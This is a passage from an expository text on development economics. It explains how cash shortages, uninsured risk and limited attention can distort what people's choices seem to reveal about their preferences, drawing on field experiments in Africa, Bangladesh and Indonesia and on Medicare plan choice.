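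The data fit the last row. In comparisons of the same household across weeks, an extra 100 dollars from sources it hardly controlled, such as rent or repayment of a loan it had made, lowered the required return by about 0.41. An emergency raised it by about 0.28, and emergencies occurred in a third of the weekly reports. The required return also fell when a household added to its savings. Wages had almost no effect, probably because people work more in the weeks when they need money. The weak effect of wages is also evidence against the idea that patience itself changed from week to week and drove both the answers and the finances. If it had, the required return should have been linked most strongly to the income that households control most.

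These effects are modest. A hundred dollars, about three times the median household's weekly income, moved the required return by only 0.28 of its usual week-to-week variation. The average required return is also too high to be anyone's borrowing rate. Households wanted an average of about 4.7 francs next week for each franc today, and 238 people took the earlier payment every time. Without the people who gave the same answer to all 24 choices, the average falls to 3.45 and the median to 1.75. Some participants may have doubted that the money would come or not engaged with the question. The Mali study is therefore good evidence that shortage of cash affects these choices, but it doesn't reliably show how much credit costs in Bamako.

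A shortage of cash also weakens a common test for *present bias*, the extra weight people give to the present. Someone looks present-biased if they take a smaller payment today over a larger one later, but wait for the larger one when both payments are a week further off. An emergency this week would produce the same reversal in a person with no such bias. Averaging over many weeks does not generally reveal how patient people are. In Dean and Sautmann's model, it does so only for households that cannot borrow or save at all, because their good and bad weeks cancel out.

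Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, conclude that money is a valid reward for measuring patience. They had students at a California university divide up to 21 dollars between two dates, and made all payments by instant bank transfer so that students could easily offset them by borrowing or saving. A student who did this would compare the experiment's interest rate with the bank's and take all the money at one date. Only a modest fraction behaved this way, and choices changed when students divided up payments they owed instead of payments they would receive. The conclusion may be right for students with bank accounts. But the result in the Mali study holds even if nobody offsets the payments, and the choices of students with steady finances are little evidence of how a household responds to a sick child.

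### A stove that pays for itself in four months

Shortage of cash can look like impatience when people choose between sums of money, and it can also distort what they seem to want when they shop. Berkouwer and Dean (2022) provide the most complete evidence in *Credit, Attention, and Externalities in the Adoption of Energy Efficient Technologies*, a study of about 1,000 households in low-income settlements of Nairobi. The households cooked on traditional charcoal stoves and spent about $5.65 a week on charcoal. A better-insulated stove, sold for $40, works the same way but uses less fuel. It saved its owners $2.28 a week, or $237 over two years (about two months of the average respondent's income), and cut cooking time by about an hour a day.

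The stove saves households money, and almost everyone can use another 237 dollars, so low value is not a plausible reason for refusing it. That explanation is harder to rule out for products like filters, because nobody can look up what clean water is worth to a family.

#### Getting an honest price

The researchers measured willingness to pay with a random-price method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964. Before the visit, they sealed a randomly chosen price between 1 cent and 29.99 dollars in an envelope. A field officer asked whether the respondent would buy the stove at 20 dollars, then tried higher or lower prices until finding the most the respondent would pay. The officer then opened the envelope. If the price inside was no higher than that amount, the respondent bought the stove at the envelope price. Otherwise, the respondent could not buy it.

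This makes it best to answer honestly, because the answer affects only whether the person buys, not the price. Suppose someone would pay up to 12 dollars. If they answer 9, they could miss the chance to buy the stove at 10, and if they answer 15, they could have to buy it at 14. Respondents practiced first on soap and hand lotion, and their answers matched what other respondents did when offered the same goods at a fixed price.

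The random prices also let the researchers measure how much the stove actually saved. Among people with the same willingness to pay, the random price determined who got a stove, so they could compare owners with non-owners.

Even an honest answer still depends on how much cash the person has.

#### What a naive reader would conclude

Households were willing to pay only 12 dollars on average. Someone who ignored cash and credit would have to attribute this low figure to impatience. At a weekly discount rate ρ, saving 2.28 dollars a week over a long period is worth about 2.28/ρ today. Setting that equal to 12 gives ρ = 0.19, or 19% a week. At that rate, 100 dollars a year from now is worth about one cent today.

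This reading is implausible even after allowing for doubts about the stove. Respondents expected to save about 89 dollars in the first year, somewhat less than the true figure, and their own estimate still implies a discount rate of about 14% a week. People who discounted the future this heavily would hardly save or invest in anything, but the average respondent had 75 dollars in savings, and nearly a quarter of stove buyers said they put the money they saved on charcoal toward school fees.

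#### The effect of a loan

The researchers offered a randomly chosen two-thirds of the households a three-month loan for the stove at 1.16% interest a month. To keep a temporary lack of cash from deciding the result, they had told all households a month earlier to have cash ready, and they gave those without a loan an extra 12 hours to find the money. The loan raised average willingness to pay by 12.54 dollars, to about 25 dollars. Spread over 12 weeks, that is about 2.10 dollars a week, slightly less than the stove would save households while they were paying for it.

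Very impatient people also like to pay later, so this result alone doesn't prove that cash was the obstacle. A household that discounted at 19% a week would pay about 31 dollars for the stove in 12 weekly installments, which is even more than households offered on those terms. But a good deal of other evidence points to a shortage of cash. More than a third of respondents had asked for a loan in the past year and been turned down. The median respondent could borrow only 10 dollars at short notice, and fewer than a quarter could borrow the full price of the stove. Berkouwer and Dean also cite measurements of impatience from another experiment in Kenya, which imply that the stove would be worth about 34 dollars up front, nearly three times what households offered. Because that experiment used money tasks, it probably already counted some shortage of cash as impatience.

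Households short of cash usually had some money. The median household had 30 dollars in savings, so many could have paid more than 12 dollars if they had been willing to draw them down. That willingness depended partly on how exposed they were to risk.

Willingness to pay was also a poor guide to who would benefit. Households that expected to save more on charcoal, or that did save more, offered no more for the stove than others, even with a loan.

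#### Reminders of savings and of costs

Households may not have thought about the savings, so the researchers tested this by giving some of them a very strong reminder. For a month, these respondents received a text message every three days asking what they had spent on charcoal. They then filled in a sheet with the savings they expected in each week of the coming year, added them up, and wrote down how they would use the money each month. They had five minutes to think, and the totals appeared on a screen while they stated their willingness to pay. The comparison group got a standard flyer and an estimate of their weekly savings.

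All this raised willingness to pay by 44 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the estimates rule out an effect above about $1.70. Households either already knew what the stove would save or learned it from the flyer. Fuel takes a large share of their budgets, so they have good reason to track what they spend on it.

Some of the households that filled in the sheet also saw what they would have to pay in each period and how much of the savings would be left afterward. Among those offered a loan, this reduced the loan's effect by 4.19 dollars, or about a third. So part of the loan's appeal was that people did not think much about the repayments. Splitting the repayments into weekly instead of monthly amounts made little difference.

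Some borrowers may also have had no intention of repaying in full. On average they repaid 72% of what they owed, and 13% repaid less than a tenth. The only penalty was losing the stove, and field officers recovered only six stoves. Someone who plans to default can name a high price without expecting to pay it. Replacing the stated amount with what each defaulter actually paid reduces the loan's effect from about 12.50 to 4.52 dollars. This correction is probably too large, since most defaulters made some payments before they stopped, which suggests that they ran into trouble later. Even so, the average amount collected per household, counting those who bought nothing as zero, rose from 3.56 dollars without the loan to 7.51 with it. The effects of neglecting future repayments and of default may overlap, so subtracting both would remove too much. The loan had a real effect, but the doubling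 of willingness to pay overstates how much of the gap came from a shortage of cash.

### Before and after payday

A loan changes both how much cash people have and when they must pay. Payday is a simpler change because it brings in money without creating a debt. In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) randomly assigned Americans with household incomes of 40,000 dollars or less to take an online survey shortly before or shortly after payday. In the study that measured patience, which had about 1,060 participants, the before-payday group had a median bank balance 31% lower than the after-payday group's and had spent 20% less in the past week.

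Participants first divided $500 between an earlier and a later check, with interest on the later one. The earlier check would go out either that day or in four weeks. Making it immediate increased the amount people put into it by $10.60 more in the before-payday group than in the after-payday group. The usual interpretation is that people become more present-biased as their money runs out.

Participants also chose between completing a shorter survey within 5 days and a 30-minute one within 35 days, and then made the same choice with both deadlines postponed by 85 days. Both groups showed present bias, since they were more inclined to put off the work when the early deadline was close, but there was no detectable difference between them. This is what one would expect if payday changed people's cash but not their patience, because having no money in the bank makes an immediate check more valuable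 but doesn't make an immediate survey more tiresome.

Comparing people with and without credit cards adds only a little evidence in the same direction. The before-payday shift toward immediate money appeared among people without a card, who presumably had less access to credit. Among people with a card, the shift was half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the difference between the two groups could itself be due to chance.

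The effect on money choices was small, about 2% of the budget. It may be an underestimate, because about 30% of the before-payday group started the survey after they had been paid. The study also covers only a brief shortage with a known end, so it doesn't test whether years of hardship change people's patience.

### Bed nets and water connections

Offering credit can also reveal demand for goods whose value isn't mainly financial. In many trials, poor households have refused health products at very low prices. When one program in Kenya began charging families 20% of the cost of deworming drugs, for example, the share taking them fell from 75% to 19%. This drop may not mean that the families cared little about worms.

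Tarozzi, Mahajan and colleagues (2014), in *Micro-Loans, Insecticide-Treated Bednets, and Malaria*, ran an experiment in 141 villages in Orissa, an Indian state where malaria is common. In a third of them, a small-loan organization offered its clients treated bed nets on credit, at full price with a year to pay. A net cost three to five days' wages for a farm worker. More than half of the households in the study said it would be difficult or impossible to borrow 500 rupees, roughly the price of two nets, yet 52% bought at least one.

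This shows that many poor households will pay the full cost of protection against malaria if they can pay over time. We cannot tell how many of them bought because of the loan, since no group of villages was offered nets for cash alone at the same time. The other two groups received free nets or nothing. Every village also had an information session about malaria, which may have increased demand.

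A trial in Tangier, Morocco, is easy to misread in the same way. *Happiness on Tap* (Devoto, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) studied 845 households without piped water at home. A connection cost between 540 and 1,340 dollars, and the water company offered an interest-free loan, repayable at 15 dollars a month over three to seven years. The researchers randomly assigned some households a visit to explain the offer and help with the paperwork. Without this help, applying meant getting a permit from the local authorities, copying identity documents and making a down payment at an office. Within six months, 69% of the households assigned a visit had bought a connection, compared with 10% of the others. Both groups could get the loan, so the difference measures the effect of the visit rather than of access to credit.

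The 59-point difference therefore measures the effect of information and help. Without a visit, most households would have seemed not to want piped water even when they could borrow to pay for it, so offering credit in an experiment may not be enough to reveal what people want. Credit was probably necessary too, since households had gone without a connection because they could not afford the fee. Those who got the visit wanted piped water a good deal. Their average water bill almost doubled, from 11 to 21 dollars a month, and they reported being happier, although the public taps had already given them clean water for free and their children were no healthier. The connection saved them time and reduced quarrels over water.

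### Three ways to separate cash from values

These studies suggest three ways to find out whether a refusal reflects what people want or what they can pay. The most direct is to relax the constraint at random, as the stove experiment did. Because chance decides who is offered the loan, any difference in purchases comes from the offer. But the offer appeals to people who are very impatient, who overlook the repayments or who don't expect to make them, as well as to people who are short of cash. Showing people the repayments when they decide, as Berkouwer and Dean did, makes them less likely to overlook the cost, and recording who repays limits how much of the difference default could explain. A loan may also be too small or too short to remove the constraint. Even with three months to pay, households offered only about 25 dollars for savings worth 214 dollars at a moderate discount rate. A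 longer loan might have raised this, but the experiment did not include one.

An observer who measures cash on hand doesn't need to make an offer. This works well when the limit is hard, as for the household with 6 dollars. Otherwise the observer also needs to know how much the household can borrow, at what rate, and what it has already set aside for rent. People are often unwilling to say. Dean and Sautmann did not ask about cash in the house, partly because they thought the answers would be too imprecise to show weekly changes. A low balance is also ambiguous, because impatient people tend to save less. Comparing only households with equal savings may therefore hide some of the differences in patience. To measure patience itself, Dean and Sautmann would need data on wealth, consumption and emergencies, and would need to know how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets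 richer. They consider these requirements extreme.

A researcher can instead use rewards other than money, such as work, food or drink. People can't easily borrow effort from next month, so these choices should depend less on credit. They can still depend on other shortages. Someone with a busy week will put off a survey for reasons unrelated to patience, and people can rearrange their other work around the task. Results may also not carry over from one reward to another. Andreoni and colleagues point to an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger in which the same people discounted effort at about 5% a year and money at about 87%. Either choices about money reflect something besides patience, or people are more patient about some rewards than others. In the second case, choices about when to do a survey are weak evidence of how someone weighs next year's charcoal bill.

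Effort tasks can also fail. Berkouwer and Dean included one in Nairobi, asking people to divide work between two visits at various exchange rates. The answers hardly changed with the rate, and the researchers concluded that participants had probably not understood the task. A working task might have shown how much of the loan's appeal came from impatience and how much from a shortage of cash, which the researchers could not separate using the loan alone.

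## Allowing for exposure to risk

Many households in the Nairobi stove experiment could have offered more for the stove by drawing on their savings. Some may have disliked risk. Economists call this *risk aversion* and count it as a preference, because it concerns how a person ranks safe outcomes against uncertain ones. Others may have had no other reserve, like the exposed household in the filter example. Risk exposure is a circumstance, and it can lead people to refuse just as risk aversion does, even if they are no more cautious by temperament than anyone else.

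### The same person with and without relatives

Suppose someone's utility is the natural logarithm of their monthly consumption, which is 100 dollars. They can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining 60 dollars or losing 40. Refusing gives them a utility of ln 100, or 4.605. Accepting gives an expected utility of ½ ln 160 + ½ ln 60, or 4.585, so they refuse, although the gamble would gain them 10 dollars on average. Now suppose that relatives will cover half of any loss. The bad outcome then leaves 80 dollars instead of 60, which raises the expected utility of accepting to 4.729, and the same person accepts. They would accept even if the relatives also claimed half of any winnings, because the expected utility would still be 4.625.

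An observer who doesn't know about the relatives will infer that the two people have different attitudes to risk. The usual measure of risk aversion is σ in the utility function u(c) = c^(1−σ)/(1−σ), where a higher σ means more aversion and σ = 1 is the logarithmic case. Without help from relatives, people with σ above about 0.83 refuse the gamble and people below that accept it, so the observer infers a σ above 0.83 for the person without relatives and below 0.83 for the person with them. But when relatives cover half the loss, anyone with σ below about 3.25 accepts. An observer who knows this can see that both people could have the same σ, somewhere between 0.83 and 3.25.

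Risks unrelated to the gamble, which economists call *background risk*, also matter. Suppose there are no relatives, but the possible loss is 35 dollars instead of 40. The person now accepts, because the gamble is worth 4.625. Then suppose their income is also equally likely to be 40 dollars above or below its usual level, independently of the gamble. Their average income hasn't changed, but losing the gamble when their income is low would leave them with only 25 dollars. Accepting is now worth 4.490 and refusing 4.518, so they refuse.

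### Cash grants and rainfall insurance in Ghana

Farmers in northern Ghana depend almost entirely on rain. Fertilizer trials there suggested that spending 60 dollars more per acre would produce 215 dollars of extra crops, yet the median farmer used no farm chemicals at all. In focus groups, farmers most often blamed a lack of capital but also mentioned the rain. Karlan, Osei and colleagues (2014), in *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*, tested both explanations with an experiment on 502 maize-growing households.

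They randomly gave 117 households cash, 135 free rainfall insurance, 95 both and 155 neither. The cash was 85 dollars an acre, or about 420 dollars per farmer. The insurance paid up to about 145 dollars an acre, roughly the value of a whole crop, if a nearby rain gauge recorded too many dry or wet days in a month. Because payouts depended on the gauge and not on the harvest, the insurance gave farmers no reason to neglect their fields.

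This design can distinguish a lack of cash from uninsured risk because the two explanations predict opposite responses to insurance. Insurance promises a farmer money later if the weather is bad, but provides none at planting time. A farmer who is short of cash but not worried about risk would invest slightly less, because expecting to be better off later makes the farmer want to eat more now. A farmer who has resources but fears losing them would invest more.

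| What holds investment back | Effect of cash alone | Effect of insurance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | none |
| Lack of cash | rises | falls |
| Uninsured risk | rises slightly or not at all | rises |
| Both | rises | falls |

In the last row, the shortage of cash dominates in Karlan and colleagues' simple model. They note that a more general model could predict either a rise or a fall.

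The researchers repeated the cash grants in a second year with new households and sold insurance at random prices. Over the two years, insurance raised spending on the farm by 266 dollars, while the control group spent about 2,058 dollars in total. Cash alone raised spending by 2 dollars, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of nearly 300 dollars. The better evidence against a pure shortage of cash is that farmers who got only insurance invested more. They cultivated about one more acre, a decision they had to make before any payout could arrive. Part of the extra spending was the family's own work, which the researchers valued at local wages, so farmers did not have to find all of it in cash.

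Insured farmers also took more of the risk that the insurance covered. They moved 9% of their land into maize, which needs rain, and became less likely to have a business or job off the farm. Their harvests came to depend more on the weather. Insurance lowered the value of the harvest by an estimated 127 dollars at the dry end of the observed range of rainfall and raised it by an estimated 344 dollars at the wet end. If farmers had held back because they didn't care about higher output, insurance would not have changed their choices this way.

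The experiment doesn't show that the extra investment was profitable, since harvests rose by no more than spending did. That result depends on how one values family labor and on the weather in just two years.

Buying insurance is an imperfect sign of risk aversion. At one subsidized price, 78% of farmers who had been promised cash grants bought it, compared with 70% of other farmers. People usually become more willing to bear risk as they get richer, so the grant should have reduced demand. One explanation Karlan and colleagues consider is that an informal safety net guarantees a minimum level of consumption. A very poor farmer who can count on this minimum has little to lose, and may act as if risk hardly matters. A grant lifts the farmer above the minimum, so there is more to lose. But wealthier farmers were no more likely to buy insurance, so the researchers lean toward another explanation,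 that the grant made farmers trust the insurer to pay. Experience affected demand too. Farmers whose insurance had paid nothing the year before were 17 or 18 percentage points less likely to buy it than farmers who had not been insured.

### Crop insurance paid for at harvest

Insurance usually requires payment up front, so a farmer who wants it may turn it down for lack of cash. In the textbook account, insurance moves money from good outcomes to bad ones. A premium due at planting also moves money from the present to the future, which is costly for anyone who can't borrow cheaply. Casaburi and Willis (2018), in *Time versus State in Insurance*, separated these two effects in an experiment with 605 sugarcane farmers in western Kenya.

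The farmers grew cane under contract for a company that supplied fertilizer and other inputs on credit and deducted the cost from their harvest revenue. The company could collect an insurance premium the same way. The policy paid out if both the farmer's plot and the surrounding group of plots yielded less than 90% of what past records predicted. It covered half the loss below that level, up to a limit. All the farmers heard about the same policy, but the researchers randomly varied the payment terms.

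| Payment terms | Farmers who bought |
|---|---|
| Full price, up front | 5% |
| 30% discount, up front | 6% |
| Full price plus 1% interest a month, deducted at harvest | 72% |

The third row shows that most of these farmers wanted protection, but someone who saw only the first two rows would conclude that they hardly minded risk. The full price was no more than the average payout, so the discounted policy returned at least 1.40 dollars on average for each dollar of premium, though more than a year later. Even with the discount, 94% turned it down. Moving the payment had the largest effect among poorer farmers, as one would expect if a shortage of cash makes bad harvests harder to survive and early payment more painful.

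Casaburi and Willis ran two smaller experiments, with 120 farmers each, to find the reason. In one, they gave some farmers slightly more than the premium in cash before offering them the insurance. This raised purchases of up-front insurance by 20 percentage points, though some farmers may have bought it to return the favor. Most farmers who could now pay still preferred to use the money for other things. In the other experiment, farmers chose between free insurance and its price in cash. When they would receive their choice in a month, 72% chose insurance, 21 points more than when they would receive it immediately. Casaburi and Willis attribute this to present bias. An ordinary high discount rate would not explain it, because someone that impatient would place little value on a payout more than a year away. However, farmers who were short of cash that day and expected to have more in a month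 would have made the same choices, just as an emergency can look like present bias in a money-now-or-later task.

Farmers may also have doubted that the company would survive. A year into the experiment, it ran into financial trouble and temporarily closed its factory, and 52% of farmers sold their cane elsewhere, which let them avoid the premium. A farmer who foresaw this would have avoided paying up front. But such doubts should not have made pay-at-harvest insurance more attractive than it would have been from a sound company, and its 72% take-up was the unusual result compared with other trials. The effect of paying at harvest was also no larger among farmers who distrusted the company. Doubts about the company probably explain at most a small part of the gap.

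Up-front payment doesn't always deter farmers this much. In Ghana, 40 to 50% of farmers paid in advance for rainfall insurance at a price equal to its average payout. Low take-up therefore has to be explained case by case, and the payment date is one of the first things to check.

### Why more villagers in Bangladesh did not leave for work

The hardest case is a choice that is both risky and unpleasant. In the Rangpur region of northwestern Bangladesh, work dries up and rice prices rise between planting and harvest, and many families go hungry. Nearby cities have jobs pulling rickshaws or working on building sites. Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak (2014), in *Underinvestment in a Profitable Technology*, offered poor households about $8.50, enough for the return bus fare, as a grant or a loan if one member left to look for work during the 2008 lean season. In villages with the offer, 58% of households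 sent someone, compared with 36% in villages without it. Among households that sent someone because of the offer, consumption by family members at home rose by 30 to 35%. A year later, with no new offer, migration was still 9 percentage points higher in the villages that had received it.

If the trip paid so well, why had these households not already gone? Their behavior alone would suggest that they did not much want the extra food.

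#### The risk of coming back with nothing

Bryan and colleagues answer that a failed trip could be disastrous, since a family that pays the fare and finds no work may fall below subsistence. Each migrant also has to find out personally whether an employer will take them on, because rickshaw owners, for example, need to trust the people who borrow their vehicles.

Several findings fit this account. Households that spent a larger share of their budget on food, and so were probably closer to subsistence, migrated less without the offer and responded more to it. General information about jobs and wages had no effect, and neither did having friends who had migrated. Many returning migrants went back to the same employer. The researchers also calculated that if families had paid for the trip themselves within a month, many more would have had only 100 to 300 taka per person for that month, when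 1,000 calories a day cost about 450.

In 2011 the researchers tested the role of risk by offering a loan that migrants did not have to repay if heavy rain hit Bogra, one of the destinations, where rain reduces outdoor work. The offer raised migration by about 14 percentage points. The loan provided credit as well as insurance, so a better test of risk is whether it had a larger effect on people for whom Bogra's weather mattered more. The loan raised migration by 30 points among households that the researchers had randomly assigned to Bogra in 2008, compared with 8 points among others. This difference is consistent with fear of risk, but a gap this large could arise by chance about one time in nine.

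Lack of bus fare is a less likely explanation. Household consumption varied so much that an extra dollar of consumption in July predicted only about 10 cents more in December. Families with incomes this unstable would often have had an extra $8.50 by luck and could have paid the fare with it.

The same instability is a problem for the risk explanation. In Bryan and colleagues' model, a σ of about 1.5 reproduces the response to the offer if households do not save up for the trip. But households that could save and look ahead would try migrating after a good season, and within a few years nearly everyone would know whether it suited them. σ has to be about 11 for enough households to still not have tried it after four years, and even 20 is too low after ten years. Yet the modest savings households held fit a σ of about 0.5. The model also includes a subsistence level, which makes people near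 it more cautious than σ alone suggests. Bryan and colleagues conclude that the required risk aversion is implausible and that their model leaves out something important.

#### Dislike of the city

In *The Welfare Effects of Encouraging Rural-Urban Migration*, Lagakos, Mobarak and Waugh (2018) propose that much of what is missing is dislike of migrating. (Mobarak worked on both papers.) Their model includes savings, seasonal and random changes in income, and differences in how productive people would be in a city. In the model, new migrants also suffer a non-monetary loss of utility, which can disappear once they have spent time in the city and may return after they go home.

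They chose the model's parameters to reproduce the experiment's main results: the 22-point rise in migration, the 30% rise in consumption and the 9-point rise in migration a year later. The model could match these results only if the dislike was large for new migrants. They then asked households from the same experiment to choose between hypothetical trips that differed in wages, the risk of unemployment, housing and how often the migrant could visit home. Better housing with an indoor latrine raised the share willing to migrate by 17.4 points, as much as a 21% increase in wages did.

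This is direct evidence that conditions in the city matter, although people may answer hypothetical questions differently from how they would act. The size of the dislike in the model is less certain. In Lagakos and colleagues' model, experience includes anything that makes the city easier, including meeting potential employers. In Bryan and colleagues' account, finding an employer removes the risk. The estimated dislike could therefore include part of that risk. People's return to the city a year later doesn't separate the two, because both fade with experience. In a 2014 experiment with 5,792 households, a subsidy again raised incomes and led to repeat migration, but that doesn't identify the cause either.

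The two accounts have since become more similar. A revision of the paper, Lagakos, Mobarak and Waugh (2020), includes migration risk alongside the dislike. The published version, Lagakos, Mobarak and Waugh (2023), concludes that subsidies help mainly by insuring vulnerable rural households, not by moving people who would be highly productive in cities. But risk plays a different role in each account. For Bryan and colleagues, poor families avoid migrating because it is a gamble they can't afford to lose. For Lagakos and colleagues, families also migrate as a fallback after bad luck at home, when they need money badly enough to put up with the city.

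The difference affects how much good a subsidy does. If fear of failure keeps people at home, most of the 30% rise in consumption is a real gain for those who go. If they stay home because they dislike the city, months of misery there offset at least part of that gain. In the 2018 model, a surprise improvement that removed the dislike on arrival tripled the welfare gains from the subsidy.

#### An experiment that could decide

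A better test would vary financial risk and housing separately. Researchers could promise some first-time migrants a minimum income if they found no work, offer others a decent room with a latrine, and give a third group both. Migrants who received only the promise would be protected from most of the financial risk but would still live in slum housing. If risk is the main obstacle, the promise should have the larger effect, especially among families near subsistence. If dislike of the housing matters more, the room should attract even families with enough savings to survive a failed trip.

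Insurance against bad luck at home would provide a second test. If fear of a failed trip stops people from migrating, the insurance should encourage migration by making failure less dangerous. If families migrate mainly to escape bad luck at home, more of them should stay once they are insured. Both effects could occur at once, so researchers would need to see who responded as well as how many.

### Modeling the fallback

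Before estimating someone's risk aversion, a researcher should record how much that person could draw from savings after a loss, who would help them, what the helpers would expect in return, and what other risks the person faces at the same time. Even simple questions help. Casaburi and Willis asked farmers whether they could meet an emergency from household savings. Fewer than a third said they could cover about $10.50, and about one in eight said they could cover $53.

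Such records aren't enough on their own, because cautious people also build up more savings and may cultivate more friends who would help. Randomly varying insurance avoids this problem, as long as it covers the risk people fear, they trust it to pay out, and they don't have to pay for it up front. Giving some people cash as well, as in Ghana, helps show whether they lacked protection or money.

The last step is to include the fallback in the model of choice. A researcher who leaves it out is still assuming one, usually that the person bears the whole loss and faces no other risks. Where the records are uncertain, it is better to calculate risk aversion under several plausible fallbacks and report the range. In the Bangladesh example, the same behavior gave an estimate of 1.5 or more than 20, depending on whether the model allowed families to save up for the bus trip.

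## Allowing for limited attention

Cash and insurance help only people who have noticed something they might buy. The unaware household in the filter example has enough money but has never thought about filters. Attention can also fail when a household knows about the filter but doesn't notice that it would save the fuel now spent on boiling water. Another household may know that two filters last different lengths of time, but not think it worth an hour of reading labels to find out which lasts longer. A reminder that filters exist would help only the unaware household. The household that boils its water needs somebody to point out the saving, and the one comparing two filters needs clearer labels.

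An observer who assumes that people notice everything will mistake all of this for low value. But if the observer allows for any kind of inattention, choices reveal nothing about preferences, as *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) points out. Suppose people choose a cheap filter 70% of the time and an expensive one 30% of the time. Perhaps they notice only the cheap one 70% of the time and only the expensive one the other 30%, and buy whichever they notice. That would explain the data perfectly whatever they preferred. In the paper's simulations, assumptions about how attention works rule out many wrong preference orderings even with limited data, but the observer still needs a basis for those assumptions.

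### What seaweed farmers did not notice

People can fail to notice things that are important to their livelihood, even after years of experience. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, tested this with seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia, who had grown seaweed for an average of 18 years. The farmers cut seaweed from the last harvest into pieces called pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow water, and harvest them about five weeks later. Of 489 farmers, 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess the best size. Only 1 or 2% could not answer similar questions about spacing.

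The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. For 65 of them, field staff sorted the pods that the farmer had cut as usual into small, medium and large, and compared how they grew. The median farmer could have earned an estimated 7% more by always using the best of these sizes instead of the average one. For the other 52 farmers, the staff tested a wider range of sizes, and the estimated gain was 38%. The staff also compared pods planted 15 and 20 centimeters apart. The farmers kept track of this distance, and most already used about 15 centimeters, which was the better choice for 80% of them. They did badly on pod size, which they did not track.

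The income estimates are rough. They assume that prices and other farming methods would stay the same. Choosing the best-performing size after the fact also tends to exaggerate its advantage, because which size does best depends partly on luck.

These farmers cut pods of all sizes and gave up income by doing so. Their behavior after the trial is evidence against two explanations that someone who had watched them for years might give, that they didn't much want the money or that they found careful cutting too tedious. They had helped plant and weigh the trial pods and had seen all the results, but the next season their pod sizes showed no detectable change compared with those of a control group. The staff then gave each farmer a simple table of the results from his own plot and pointed out the best size. About two months later, the farmers' pods, which had averaged 106 grams at the start,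 were 7 grams heavier than they would have been without the trial and the table, judging by the control group.

The 7-gram effect is only weakly significant, and it loses significance when each farmer is compared with himself. The difference between the responses before and after the table is more reliable, with at most a 1.5% probability of arising by chance. The change in pod size also came mainly from farmers whose own pods the staff had sorted. Farmers in the wider trial, who had more to gain, hardly changed theirs.

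Hanna and colleagues explain the farmers' behavior with a model in which inattention perpetuates itself. A farmer who thinks pod size is unlikely to matter doesn't keep track of it. His pods then vary in size at random, which gives him enough data to find the best size, but he can't connect a good harvest with a size he never noted. The model differs from *rational inattention*, the theory that people know what is worth their attention and ignore something only when learning about it would take more effort than it is worth. Under that theory, people can't lose more by ignoring something than they save in effort, so an observer could reasonably infer that what people ignore matters little to them. Hanna and colleagues' model puts no such limit on the loss.

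A survey can include a simple question about what people do about a particular feature of their work or purchases. If they can't say, an observer should not treat their behavior as a choice about that feature. If they already keep track of it, reminders will probably have little effect, as with fuel costs in the Nairobi stove experiment.

### Options that people never consider

Economists call the options a person actually weighs a *consideration set*. Surveys or eye-tracking can help identify it, but most purchase records include neither. *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) shows how to estimate consideration sets from how people respond to price changes.

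Suppose customers have an insurance plan that renews automatically. If they compare all the plans every year, only price differences matter, so raising the price of their current plan by $100 has the same effect as cutting the price of every rival plan by $100. But customers who aren't looking at rival plans will notice only the increase in their own bill, which may prompt them to compare plans.

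In an invented example, 20% of customers compare plans and half of those switch, so 10% of all customers switch. If all rivals cut their prices by $100, 70% of the comparers switch, which is 14% of customers. A $100 increase in the current plan's price makes switching just as attractive to comparers, but it also raises the share who compare from 20% to 30%, so 21% of customers switch. Dividing 21 by 14 gives 1.5, the factor by which the share of comparers grew. An observer can calculate this from the switching rates without knowing who compared plans.

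For small price changes, the corresponding formula is

∂ log μ/∂p₀ = (1/sⱼ) × (∂sⱼ/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂pⱼ),

where μ is the share of customers who compare plans, p₀ and s₀ are the price and market share of the current plan, and pⱼ and sⱼ are those of a rival. With full attention, the two terms in the last bracket are equal and the right-hand side is zero.

This gives the growth in attention but not its level. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone would compare plans if their current one became expensive enough. If the share of customers who compare plans would have to grow fivefold to include everyone, it must now be 20%. An observer who assumed full attention would conclude that 90% of customers preferred their current plan, when only half of those who compared plans did.

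The method works only if price affects attention. If the same 20% of customers compared plans whatever the price, the responses would be symmetric and the observer would find no sign of inattention. The method also requires that the unobserved causes of attention be unrelated to unobserved tastes, and that the price of at least one rival not affect whether people start comparing. A shortage of cash could produce the same asymmetry as inattention, because a family that can't afford a higher premium has to leave its plan when the price rises but doesn't have to move when a rival gets cheaper. Researchers should therefore account for cash constraints before inferring inattention.

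To check the method, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl had 149 Yale students make 50 choices each from random subsets of ten bookstore products. More expensive products were more likely to be shown. A standard model that assumed the students always saw all ten products estimated the effect of price on utility at −0.05 per dollar. The correct figure, estimated using the products actually shown, was about −0.17. The standard model understated how much the students disliked high prices because it didn't account for expensive products being shown more often. The new method estimated −0.16 or −0.20, depending on the fitting technique, without using data on which products had been shown.

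They then applied it to 79,286 people in Medicare Part D, the American prescription-drug insurance program for older people. Each had about 12 plans to choose from, and 94% kept the plan they had. Their decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to rival plans' premiums. A model with full attention could explain so little switching only if getting used to a new plan cost people the equivalent of 1,224 dollars. Allowing for inattention reduced this to 287 dollars. It also changed people's estimated attitude to risk from liking it to disliking it. On average, people considered about two plans.

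The two models have opposite implications for a policy that automatically moves people to the cheapest plan but lets them opt out. Under full attention, everyone would go back to their old plan, so the policy would have no effect. Under limited attention, 96% of those moved would stay in the new plan. Moving everyone not already in the cheapest plan would have a small average benefit, because many would save less than it cost them to adjust. Moving only the 24% whose savings exceeded that cost would benefit them by about 479 dollars each. These figures come from simulations that hold premiums fixed, and nobody had tried the policy. Unlike the Yale experiment, the Medicare data also don't show which plans people had looked at, so the estimates depend more heavily on the model.

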